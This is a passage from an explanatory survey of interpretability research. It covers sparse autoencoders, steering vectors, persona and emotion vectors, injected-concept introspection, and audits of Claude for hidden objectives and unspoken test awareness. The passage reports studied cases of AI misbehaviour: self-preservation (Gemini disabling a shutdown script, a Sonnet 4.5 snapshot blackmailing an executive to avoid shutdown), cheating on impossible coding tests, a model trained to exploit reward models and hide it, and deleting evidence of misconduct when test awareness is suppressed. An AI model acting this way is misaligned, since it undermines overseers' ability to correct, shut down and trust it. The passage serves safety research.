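In feature absorption, a narrower feature takes over part of a broader feature's role, so the broader feature stays off in some of the cases it appears to cover. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as perpendicular directions. A dictionary with one feature for each needs both to reconstruct "short". As with "the" and "physics" in the one-layer experiment, a single feature that points along the sum of the two directions lowers the L1 penalty from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$. If that feature replaces the one for "short", the "starts with S" feature still activates on "snake" and "silver", but no longer on "short".

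Newer SAE designs don't remove this incentive. If the penalty depends on the number of active features, the reduction is even larger, from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, point out that a researcher who looks only at the texts that activate such a feature won't notice the exception, because those texts all fit the label.

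The size of the dictionary also affects which features it contains, as feature splitting had already shown. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask and colleagues, 2025) argues that no size gives a single correct set of features. Smaller dictionaries miss concepts that larger ones include, and features in larger dictionaries often break down into simpler features. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

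Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features when only their random starting weights differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose tested this with SAEs of about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were the same from one run to another, whereas a model's neurons are the same for everyone who studies it.

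SAEs also leave part of every activation unexplained. This error seems to have structure, so researchers may not be able to ignore it as they could random noise. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) cites evidence that the original activation predicts a substantial part of the error. Google DeepMind notes that larger dictionaries capture concepts that smaller ones missed, and sees no sign that the error will go away.

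Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. SAEBench, a set of eight tests that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, showed that SAEs that do better on this measure don't reliably perform better in practice. For example, Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts.

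### Choosing better features

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* had underrated SAEs because its features had poor labels. They took their labels from the topic tags that users gave posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, instead of having a language model write them. For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity in a post predicted whether the post had the tag. They discarded rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches.

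Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features produced far higher scores than *AxBench* had reported for SAEs. In several cases, the scores were about as high as those *AxBench* reported for LoRA, though prompting still did better.

The comparison with LoRA is slightly uneven because LoRA's scores came from the original *AxBench* concepts. The new concepts were simple topics such as dinosaurs and Formula 1, and prompting also scored higher on them than on the original ones. The method didn't work well on Llama 3.1 8B. But the features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even under their original Neuronpedia labels, which is good evidence that the choice of feature matters.

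Jørgensen and Hansen also write that *AxBench* used the same steering strength for every feature, while they chose one for each. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept in *AxBench*, so this probably doesn't explain the improvement.

In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, Gemma with an alcohol feature turned up correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5 out of 2. In another, with a China feature turned up, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored 0. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, and think it is more useful for checking labels than in products.

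If a dictionary has split a concept into several features, steering with one of them may miss much of the concept. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that combine a hundred or more features. These methods rank features by how differently they behave on contrasting examples and use the highest-ranked ones. In one test, the researchers kept the top 50 and drew another 50 at random from the next 100. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100. Their method starts with the highest-ranked features and adds others that point in similar directions, even if those rank lower.

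The best SAE method beat contrastive activation addition on five of six combinations of model and task. On Llama 2 7B, its success rate at making text less toxic was 85.3%, compared with 67.9% for contrastive activation addition and 62.8% without steering. Some of the improvements came with less fluent text. The SAE methods also need the same kind of contrasting examples as an ordinary steering vector, so they lose the SAE's advantage of working without labels.

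Anthropic tried to predict which features would steer the model by looking at their connections to later features. Of the two "green" features described earlier, one was connected to naming colours and the other to colour codes. Inhibiting the first changed the model's answer to a question about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second had no effect on this answer. But inhibiting the second made the model give the code for blue when it was asked for the code for green.

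For a broader test, Anthropic's researchers collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, its results were:

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
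| Texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Connections helped, but even the best result is closer to chance than to a perfect score, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The first score is near chance partly because the researchers chose features that looked alike, but it still shows that the texts people normally use to label a feature can be almost no help in predicting its effect.

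### Unexpected effects of steering

Turning a feature up can produce something its label doesn't mention. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" in Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B. Without steering, the model included such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When the feature was turned up to a strength of 500, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, though fewer than half of those answers were fully coherent. At 1,000, the disclaimers were gone. Gemma 2 2B provided a clearer example, in which turning a similar feature down replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we".

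It isn't clear how common this is. A search through 50 of Qwen's features found no other coherent example, but by the time steering was strong enough to change the model's style, it had usually damaged the text. Standard checks for repetition and length missed much of this damage. In some settings, they found no broken answers even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Other steering studies that rely on such checks may have missed similar damage.

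Steering one feature at a time can also hide what several features do together. Qwen could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre when the researchers suppressed any one of three features, but it often filled its answers with placeholder text when they suppressed all three. Under a strict test, 7 of 72 answers contained such text, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers used random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount.

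Some side effects are predictable, however. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistently each feature changed the output across different texts and how many later features it disturbed. Duan then predicted both from statistics that don't require steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features. For one measure of consistency, the rank correlation between prediction and result ranged from 0.40 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.59 in Pythia-70M.

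Duan also used the predictions to choose features and tested them on new texts. In Llama 3.1 8B, features predicted to steer cleanly disturbed about a quarter fewer later features, relative to the size of their effect, than those predicted to steer badly, but they were no more consistent. In Pythia-70M, the features predicted to steer cleanly were more consistent but didn't reliably disturb fewer others. The most useful statistic differed between models, so researchers would have to repeat the measurements for each model. The study measured changes in token scores and later features, not in what the models wrote.

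### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In its December 2025 post, the team said it had been a mistake to measure its work by reconstruction accuracy at a given sparsity, which it had improved without knowing how much accuracy any practical use would require. It gave SAE research a lower priority because the results didn't seem to justify the field's investment, and it gave up the goal of completely reverse engineering a neural network.

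The team calls its new approach pragmatic interpretability. Researchers pick a problem that matters for safety, find a task on a current model where success would show real progress on that problem, and try the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

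Some readers thought this approach would discourage important discoveries. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that these often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique from 2026, objects to judging interpretability only against methods that ignore a model's internals. It argues that interpretability has overhead those methods don't have, so the comparison would favor work that scores well over work that produces understanding.

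Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may lead to the biggest breakthroughs, and says its own team disagrees about how much of it to do. But it argues that a task can also test understanding, such as finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model or predicting what an intervention will do. This is a good reply, because someone who understands a mechanism should be able to predict something about it. It doesn't apply to *AxBench* or the probing study, though. Both measured performance, and an SAE could perform worse than a simpler method and still help explain how a model works.

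### Which method suits which task

When researchers can already give examples of a concept, the evidence suggests that a linear probe or a difference of means usually detects it at least as well as an SAE feature and is much easier to make. For changing what a model writes, prompting is the best first choice, followed by finetuning. Steering vectors are more useful when a prompt would defeat the purpose, such as when researchers want a model to stop noticing that it is being tested.

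SAEs are most useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for. Google DeepMind still recommends them for this, citing features that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names. *AxBench* and the probing study couldn't test this ability, because both started from a list of known concepts. The evidence that SAEs can discover concepts therefore comes mainly from individual successes. Researchers also have to check each discovery with an intervention, because a feature's label is a poor guide to its effects.

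## Steering vectors for character traits, emotions and introspection (2025 to 2026)

Prompting usually changes a model's answers more effectively than a steering vector does, but a vector has uses that a prompt doesn't. Researchers can measure a model's activations along the vector, add it during training and remove it afterwards, or add it without telling the model and ask whether anything has changed. From August 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used vectors for character traits, emotions and single words in all these ways. They made the vectors by subtracting average activations, much as in contrastive activation addition. Names such as "evil" and "desperate" suggest facts about a model's character or state of mind, which are harder to establish than a change in its answers.

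### From a written trait to a vector

In August 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. The team included Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, but worked with small open models from the Qwen and Llama families rather than Claude. They mainly studied the traits of evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up).

The method needs only the trait's name and a short description. A language model uses these to write pairs of opposed system prompts, questions that could bring out the trait, and instructions for scoring the answers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists some of the prompts for "evil". One pair contrasts an instruction that the model's responses "should demonstrate evil intentions" with an instruction to give ethical and helpful responses.

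The model answers the questions with both kinds of prompt, and the researchers discard any answer that doesn't fit its prompt. At each layer, they average the residual stream over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other to get a vector. Persona vectors avoid the bias towards "A" or "B" seen in contrastive activation addition, but they can pick up any other difference between the two sets of answers, such as a theatrical tone.

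The choice of the second prompt also matters, because two vectors with the same name can come from different contrasts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same method for sycophancy, but its second prompt is simply an instruction to be helpful.

### Tracking drift and flagging training data

Researchers can track a trait by taking the dot product of the model's activations with the trait's persona vector. In the earlier three-number example, the activation $(1, 2, 0)$ had a dot product of 2 with the vector $v = (2, 0, 1)$. If that value rises to 7 during a conversation or finetuning, the model has moved towards the trait.

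Researchers can use the same measure to check training data before training. For each question, they compare the answer in the data with the answer the model would have written. If the answer in the data has a dot product of 7 and the model's own answer has a dot product of 2, the difference of 5 suggests that training on the answer in the data would push the model towards the trait. They use the difference because some questions produce a high value whatever the answer is.

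Researchers at Anthropic, the University of Oxford and the research programme MATS later had three open models play 275 roles. They found a main direction with teachers and advisers at one end and ghosts and bards at the other, which they called the Assistant Axis and used to track a model's overall character. The Decoder describes the study in *Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots ...*.

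In simulated conversations about coding, the models stayed near the assistant end. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI consciousness, and in several cases a model began to reinforce a user's delusions. Keeping activations within their normal range along the axis reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without hurting benchmark results.

That intervention is good evidence that the drift contributes to harmful answers. But pushing a model far from the assistant end could also make it write in a mystical, theatrical style, so the direction captures writing style as well as whatever makes a model behave as an assistant.

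### Adding a bad trait during training

Subtracting a persona vector while a model writes can suppress a trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector for the bad trait during finetuning and removes it afterwards.

The example above can show why this might work. Suppose the training answers require a dot product of 7 and the model starts at 2. Ordinary finetuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 5. If the researchers add $v$ once during training, the dot product is already 7, so the weights don't need to change to raise it. When they remove $v$, the model returns to 2. If they add only $0.6v$, which supplies 3, training still changes the weights to supply the other 2, and the model ends at 4 after the vector is removed.

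This simple picture reduces the trait to one number, but training can change many other things. In a follow-up, Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether it also left refusals unchanged in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They finetuned three models on answers that showed either sycophancy or hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3.

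Without steering, finetuning raised the traits from 4–34% in the original models to 89–100%. The table shows the effect of the strongest steering. Its last two columns show how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, succeeded.

| Model and trait | Trait, strength 3 | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
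| Qwen 2.5 7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering weakened the trait in all six cases, but in five of them most of the trait remained. The hallucination vector affected refusals much more than it affected hallucination. Most of the effect on refusals had appeared by a steering strength of 1.25, at which the models still scored above 96% for hallucination.

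The side effect was welcome in this case, but one wouldn't expect it from the vector's name. Finetuning on the hallucination data had apparently made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, and Tang and colleagues think steering may mostly have counteracted this. Perhaps inventing an answer and carrying out a harmful request both involve answering when the model would normally decline, and the vector captures some of this.

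The sycophancy results were small and inconsistent. In the larger Qwen model, success on HarmBench ended where it began, while compliance with unsafe prompts from another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points as the strength changed, so none of these effects would have shown up on a knowledge test. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a small change such as Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9% is weak evidence of harm. The large drops with the hallucination vector occurred in all three models and are much less likely to be due to chance.

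The same steering strength can also affect models differently. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) applied an "evil" vector to versions of the open model Apertus saved during its pretraining. A strength of 0.5 made the early versions incoherent, so the researchers used 0.2 for those and 0.5 for the later ones.

### Asking a model about an injected concept

Language models readily describe their own thinking, but the descriptions can be wrong, as when Haiku explained how it added 36 and 59. Usually nobody can check them, because nobody knows what is in the activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, Lindsey addressed this by inserting a known concept into the activations.

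To make a vector for "dust", for example, he recorded the model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about dust." He then subtracted its average activation for the same request with other words in place of "dust". In the test, he told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the answer.

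Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the tested model answered coherently, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before using the word for that concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. In one failure, the tested model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal state, and only then reported the word as an injected thought.

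Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 random words. In 100 control trials without an injection, it never reported one, and neither did the other Claude models that Anthropic had released. The true rate of false reports could still be above zero, since a rate of 3% would produce none in 100 trials about once in 20 attempts, but even 3% is far below 20%.

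The 20% result comes from the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and a well-chosen strength. When the vector was too weak, the model usually reported nothing. When it was too strong, the concept dominated the model's output. For example, a model with the "vegetables" vector wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me" instead of answering the question.

The controls were necessary because some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals often reported injected thoughts when there were none. Base models also gave many false reports, and their scores were no better than zero after Lindsey subtracted those reports.

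### Rival explanations for the reports

Steering towards a word makes a model talk about it, so it isn't surprising that a model can name the injected concept once it has said that it detects something. Its initial yes does need explaining. An injection might make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to any question, or less sure of itself. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it didn't say yes more often. This rules out a general bias towards yes, but a narrower one could remain, because an injection might change the model's answer more easily when the question is about its own state than when the answer is familiar.

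Another possibility is that the vector pushes the model to mention the word, and that claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to do so. In a variation, the prompt invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the word without claiming to detect a thought, but it still reported the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

Lindsey considers the possibility that the remaining effect comes from a mechanism that developed for some other purpose and registers activations that don't fit the context. Such a mechanism can't respond only to the size of the disturbance, and it seems to be more sensitive to some directions than to others. The model didn't report any random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual strength, and even then it did so on only 9 of 100 trials.

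Opus 4.1 also described the injected thoughts in detail, for example as "overly intense". Lindsey could check the model's claims about whether a concept was injected and which one it was, but not these descriptions, which he warns the model may be making up. He also did not directly find an internal representation of the fact "I am having this thought", which his definition of introspection requires.

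A second experiment tested whether models use their earlier activations without being asked to introspect. The researcher wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally, the model replied that the word was an accident. When the researcher had also injected "bread" into the activations before that point, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for saying it.

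Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" only after the word had appeared, didn't have the same effect. The model's answers about whether it meant to say something therefore seem to depend on its earlier computations as well as the text. The injection worked best slightly over halfway through the model, at an earlier layer than in the first experiment, which suggests that the two abilities depend on different mechanisms.

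These results are good evidence that activations can influence what Opus 4.1 reports about them by a route other than the text it has already written. Such reports still aren't trustworthy, since the model missed about four in five injections even under the best conditions. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. He also advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness.

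### Vectors for 171 emotions

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published "Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters experience one of 171 emotions. To make a vector for each emotion, they recorded the model's activations on that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the stories. Each vector primarily represents the emotion of someone in a text.

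Emotion vectors also respond to text that doesn't name the emotion. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* gives the example of a user who has taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks whether to take more. As the researchers raised the dose in the question from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. Only the number changed, so the "afraid" vector can't be responding just to words about fear. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a separate study at ICML 2026, used only input texts without emotion words so that its results wouldn't depend on them.

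The vectors follow the current situation rather than a lasting mood. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and afterwards they may go back to representing Claude's own situation. High activity along the "afraid" vector could therefore concern the user, a character or the assistant.

### Blackmail and cheating

In one experiment, an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It read emails showing that the chief technology officer was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Anthropic reports that the released version rarely behaves this way.

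The "desperate" vector became much more active while the model was weighing its options and deciding on blackmail, and returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. Adding that vector made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it less so. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports a blackmail rate of 72% with steering towards desperation and away from calm, and 0% with steering the opposite way. The Decoder describes the effects of the two vectors separately.

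Moderate steering with the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Counting only blackmail attempts would make the stronger setting look safer, though the model was still doing harm. Results at one strength are also a poor guide to results at another.

In a second experiment, the model was given coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task was to add up a list of numbers within an unrealistically short time. As the model's attempts failed, the activation of the "desperate" vector rose. The model then wrote a shortcut based on a mathematical property shared by all the test lists, which passed the tests without solving the general problem. Adding the "desperate" vector made such cheating more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it less common.

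When the researchers reduced "calm", the model's text contained outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they increased "desperate" instead, the model cheated just as often, but in some cases its reasoning looked methodical, with no sign of emotion to warn someone reading only the text.

For this reason, Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors for spikes in desperation or panic, which could warn of bad behaviour before it happens. The steering result only partly supports this idea. The researchers had added the "desperate" vector themselves, so the result doesn't show how often the vector would be highly active in a model that cheats calmly without steering. False alarms are also likely. For example, the "angry" vector became active when a user asked for help getting young people on low incomes to spend more, and the model recognised that the request was harmful.

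### What a functional emotion would be

Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour in ways that resemble how emotions influence people. The emotion paper doesn't claim that Claude has subjective experiences. When Anthropic describes a model as acting desperate, it means that a particular pattern of activity is present and has measurable effects.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even "functional" is too strong. In their view, an emotion both interprets a situation and reorganises how a person processes everything else, for example by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions. They accept that Claude does something like the first. For the second, they see only a change in what the model writes, which any other feature of the context could also produce. They conclude that the vectors represent concepts of emotions rather than emotions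 themselves, and their argument doesn't rest on Claude's lack of a body or of conscious feeling.

The blackmail experiment shows that the direction influences Claude's behaviour, but not whether it represents a state of the model or an idea in the text. Steering can change behaviour in either case. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature also changed Claude's behaviour dramatically, even though that feature represents a bridge rather than a state of the model.

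One of the psychologists' weaker arguments is that the same emotion produces variable patterns of activity in human brains, while Claude has one consistent vector for each emotion. Averaging over many stories produces a single vector however much the stories differ, so the consistency may come from the method.

They also write that Claude's attention doesn't narrow, since each pass through the network has a fixed structure. Within that structure, though, the model calculates its attention weights from the residual stream, where the emotion vectors are, so adding the "desperate" vector could change which parts of a prompt the model attends to, and for how long. Researchers could measure this directly, and a lasting change would be closer than a higher rate of blackmail to the evidence that Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

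## Auditing Claude for hidden aims and unspoken awareness of tests (2025 to 2026)

Auditors want to discover things about a model that nobody knew. Testing whether a method can do this is hard, because nobody has a list of an ordinary model's hidden aims to check the findings against. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues therefore trained a model to have a concealed aim and had teams of researchers look for it.

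### A model trained to please its graders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained in two stages to exploit the faults of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. In the first stage, the model was trained on invented documents about an academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 preferences as common to all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

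To succeed, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned which features reward models favour and is exploiting this. Noticing that it puts chocolate in every recipe identifies only a symptom. Marks and colleagues tested teams that could only talk to the model and teams that could also examine its internals. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in this early work depended crucially on access to the training data.

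SAEs helped, but possibly only as a way to search that data. An auditor who reads the texts that activate a suspicious feature may find the invented documents immediately. Trenton Bricken and others later gave the same audit to an AI agent. The agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but it failed with an SAE whose training text didn't include the invented documents. The model was the same both times, so the difference came from the SAE's training text.

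Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two possible reasons. The SAE may work mainly as a search engine for incriminating text, or it may fail to learn features for concepts that are rare in its own training data. Either would be a serious limitation in a real audit, where the harmful data may be very rare or absent.

### Comparing two stages of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no planted aim, often remarked during safety tests that it was being tested. If it behaved well only because it recognised the tests, the results would make it look safer than it was. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes an attempt to check this by examining the model's internals.

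The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot, a version of the model saved during post-training. The SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, so the researchers could use its features to describe every snapshot. They then ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same texts and looked for the features whose average activation had increased most.

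Four features related to artificial or fictional material stood out. The table shows where they ranked among the features that increased most on four sets of tests. A dash means the feature wasn't in the top ten. Honeypots are invented situations that tempt the model to do something wrong.

| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
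| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

For the honeypots, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the features couldn't have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. Features hardly changed on ordinary documents. But most of the other features in the top ten had no obvious connection with tests and responded to things like word fragments and colons in structured data, and the researchers had to decide which features were worth pursuing.

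Some changes suggested that the model's character had improved too. A feature for mystical and often harmful AI personas became less active on the honeypots, as did one for prompts that try to make a model misbehave by describing misaligned AIs.

The researchers also compared versions without using an SAE. If $z_{\text{old}}$ and $z_{\text{new}}$ are the scores that two versions give a token, they generated text using

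$$z' = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a token whose score rose from 1 to 3 between versions gets a score of 5, so the method exaggerates whatever training changed. Exaggerating the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made the model write more often, and earlier in its answers, that it was in a test. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 treated the scenario as real, while the exaggerated version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure the model.

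### Suppressing the awareness of a test

The researchers steered against 14 vectors at every token position to test whether this awareness affected Sonnet 4.5's behavior. Ten were SAE features, including the four in the table. The other four came from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

Given 100 honeypot prompts without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in over 80% of cases and never took a misaligned action. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors significantly reduced these remarks. Suppressing some of the vectors also led to misaligned actions, on at most 8–9% of prompts. For most vectors, the rate was between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, took misaligned actions about 11% of the time without steering.

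As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The random features reduced the remarks less than the chosen features did and never produced a misaligned action, so the misconduct wasn't just caused by disturbing the model. The control is weaker for the four vectors from contrasting prompts, because the researchers hadn't scaled them to the same length as the SAE features. They also chose the steering strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that didn't garble the text.

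In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed a vector representing the idea of being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the evidence. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal. However, the steered model didn't discuss the deletion, as unsteered models usually do when they misbehave, so the intervention may also have made it reason less carefully.

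The effect depended heavily on the test. On 50 research sabotage prompts, suppression led to misaligned actions in one or a few cases, up from none. On the financial crimes test, it led to none. An earlier snapshot was more sensitive to suppression, and its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that awareness of tests explained some, but not all, of the model's improvement during training.

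In longer simulated conversations, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature made Sonnet 4.5 use personal data marked "DO NOT USE" to train another model. The strongest vectors again had larger effects than random features. The model mostly misbehaved by going along with harmful instructions, and it didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Another explanation is that the vectors combine awareness of a test with ethical concern, so subtracting them removes both. The contrasting prompts don't involve good or bad conduct, and the examples that activate the features most strongly don't suggest that the features represent ethics, so this explanation is less likely but still possible. Even if awareness is the cause, the model isn't necessarily putting on an act for its testers, because recognising a test might simply remind it of its principles.

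To look for the same connection without steering, the researchers also collected 1,000 answers to the honeypots from the earlier snapshot. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the four features distinguished good conduct from bad only slightly better than chance. So the features seem to play some part in the model's normal behaviour but explain little of why it behaves well on one occasion and badly on another.

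### Asking questions about an activation

Both the comparison and the suppression relied on short labels for features, and on researchers who already had an idea of what to look for. A more direct approach is an activation oracle, a language model finetuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

Karvonen and colleagues introduced these models in *Activation Oracles* (December 2025). They trained the oracles on questions with known answers, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text around an activation. The last task needs no labels, so it can use almost any text. The researchers report that the oracles could also answer kinds of questions substantially different from those in training.

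An oracle can answer correctly without having found something the original model was using. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. If the text mentions "my patients" and the question is whether the user is a doctor, an oracle that recovers those words can infer the answer even if the original model never did. The paper proposes several changes to partly reduce such problems, including better training conversations and using activations from several layers and positions.

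The question can also reveal the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10%. In one case, a user had asked the model how to get past electronic locks, and the oracle explained the model's answer with an invented story about memorable brand names. Their simple training recipe probably made such errors more common.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

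Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't need a question. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at around the same time. An NLA consists of two language models, and its training repeats four steps:

1. Take an activation $h$ from the model under study.
2. Have one language model, the verbaliser, receive the activation and write a description $z$ of it.
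3. Have the other, the reconstructor, read only the description and produce an activation $\hat{h}$.
4. Compare $\hat{h}$ with $h$. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors.

The loss is the average squared error, and the researchers report how much better it is than always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

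FVE is the fraction of variance explained. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

Both language models start as copies of the model under study. A plain copy can't read an activation from a middle layer, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Opus to read a text and imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of it. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. But the verbaliser learned from Claude's guesses about what a model thinks, and the researchers acknowledge that these introduce unknown biases.

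The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code, hiding information in the wording that a human reader can't see. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so there is little sign of such a code.

False statements are a bigger problem. In one case, the NLA reported the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that contained nothing like it. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check claims in the descriptions against the original texts. Claims about a text's general subject were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones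 did, but the difference was too noisy to judge single claims by. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

All of these checks concern the text, which anyone can read, but nobody can check a description of what a model was thinking in the same way. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar point about implausible descriptions. A description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe is unlikely to be right, but researchers can't rule out that it describes something in the model's computation.

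### What the descriptions found in Claude Opus 4.6

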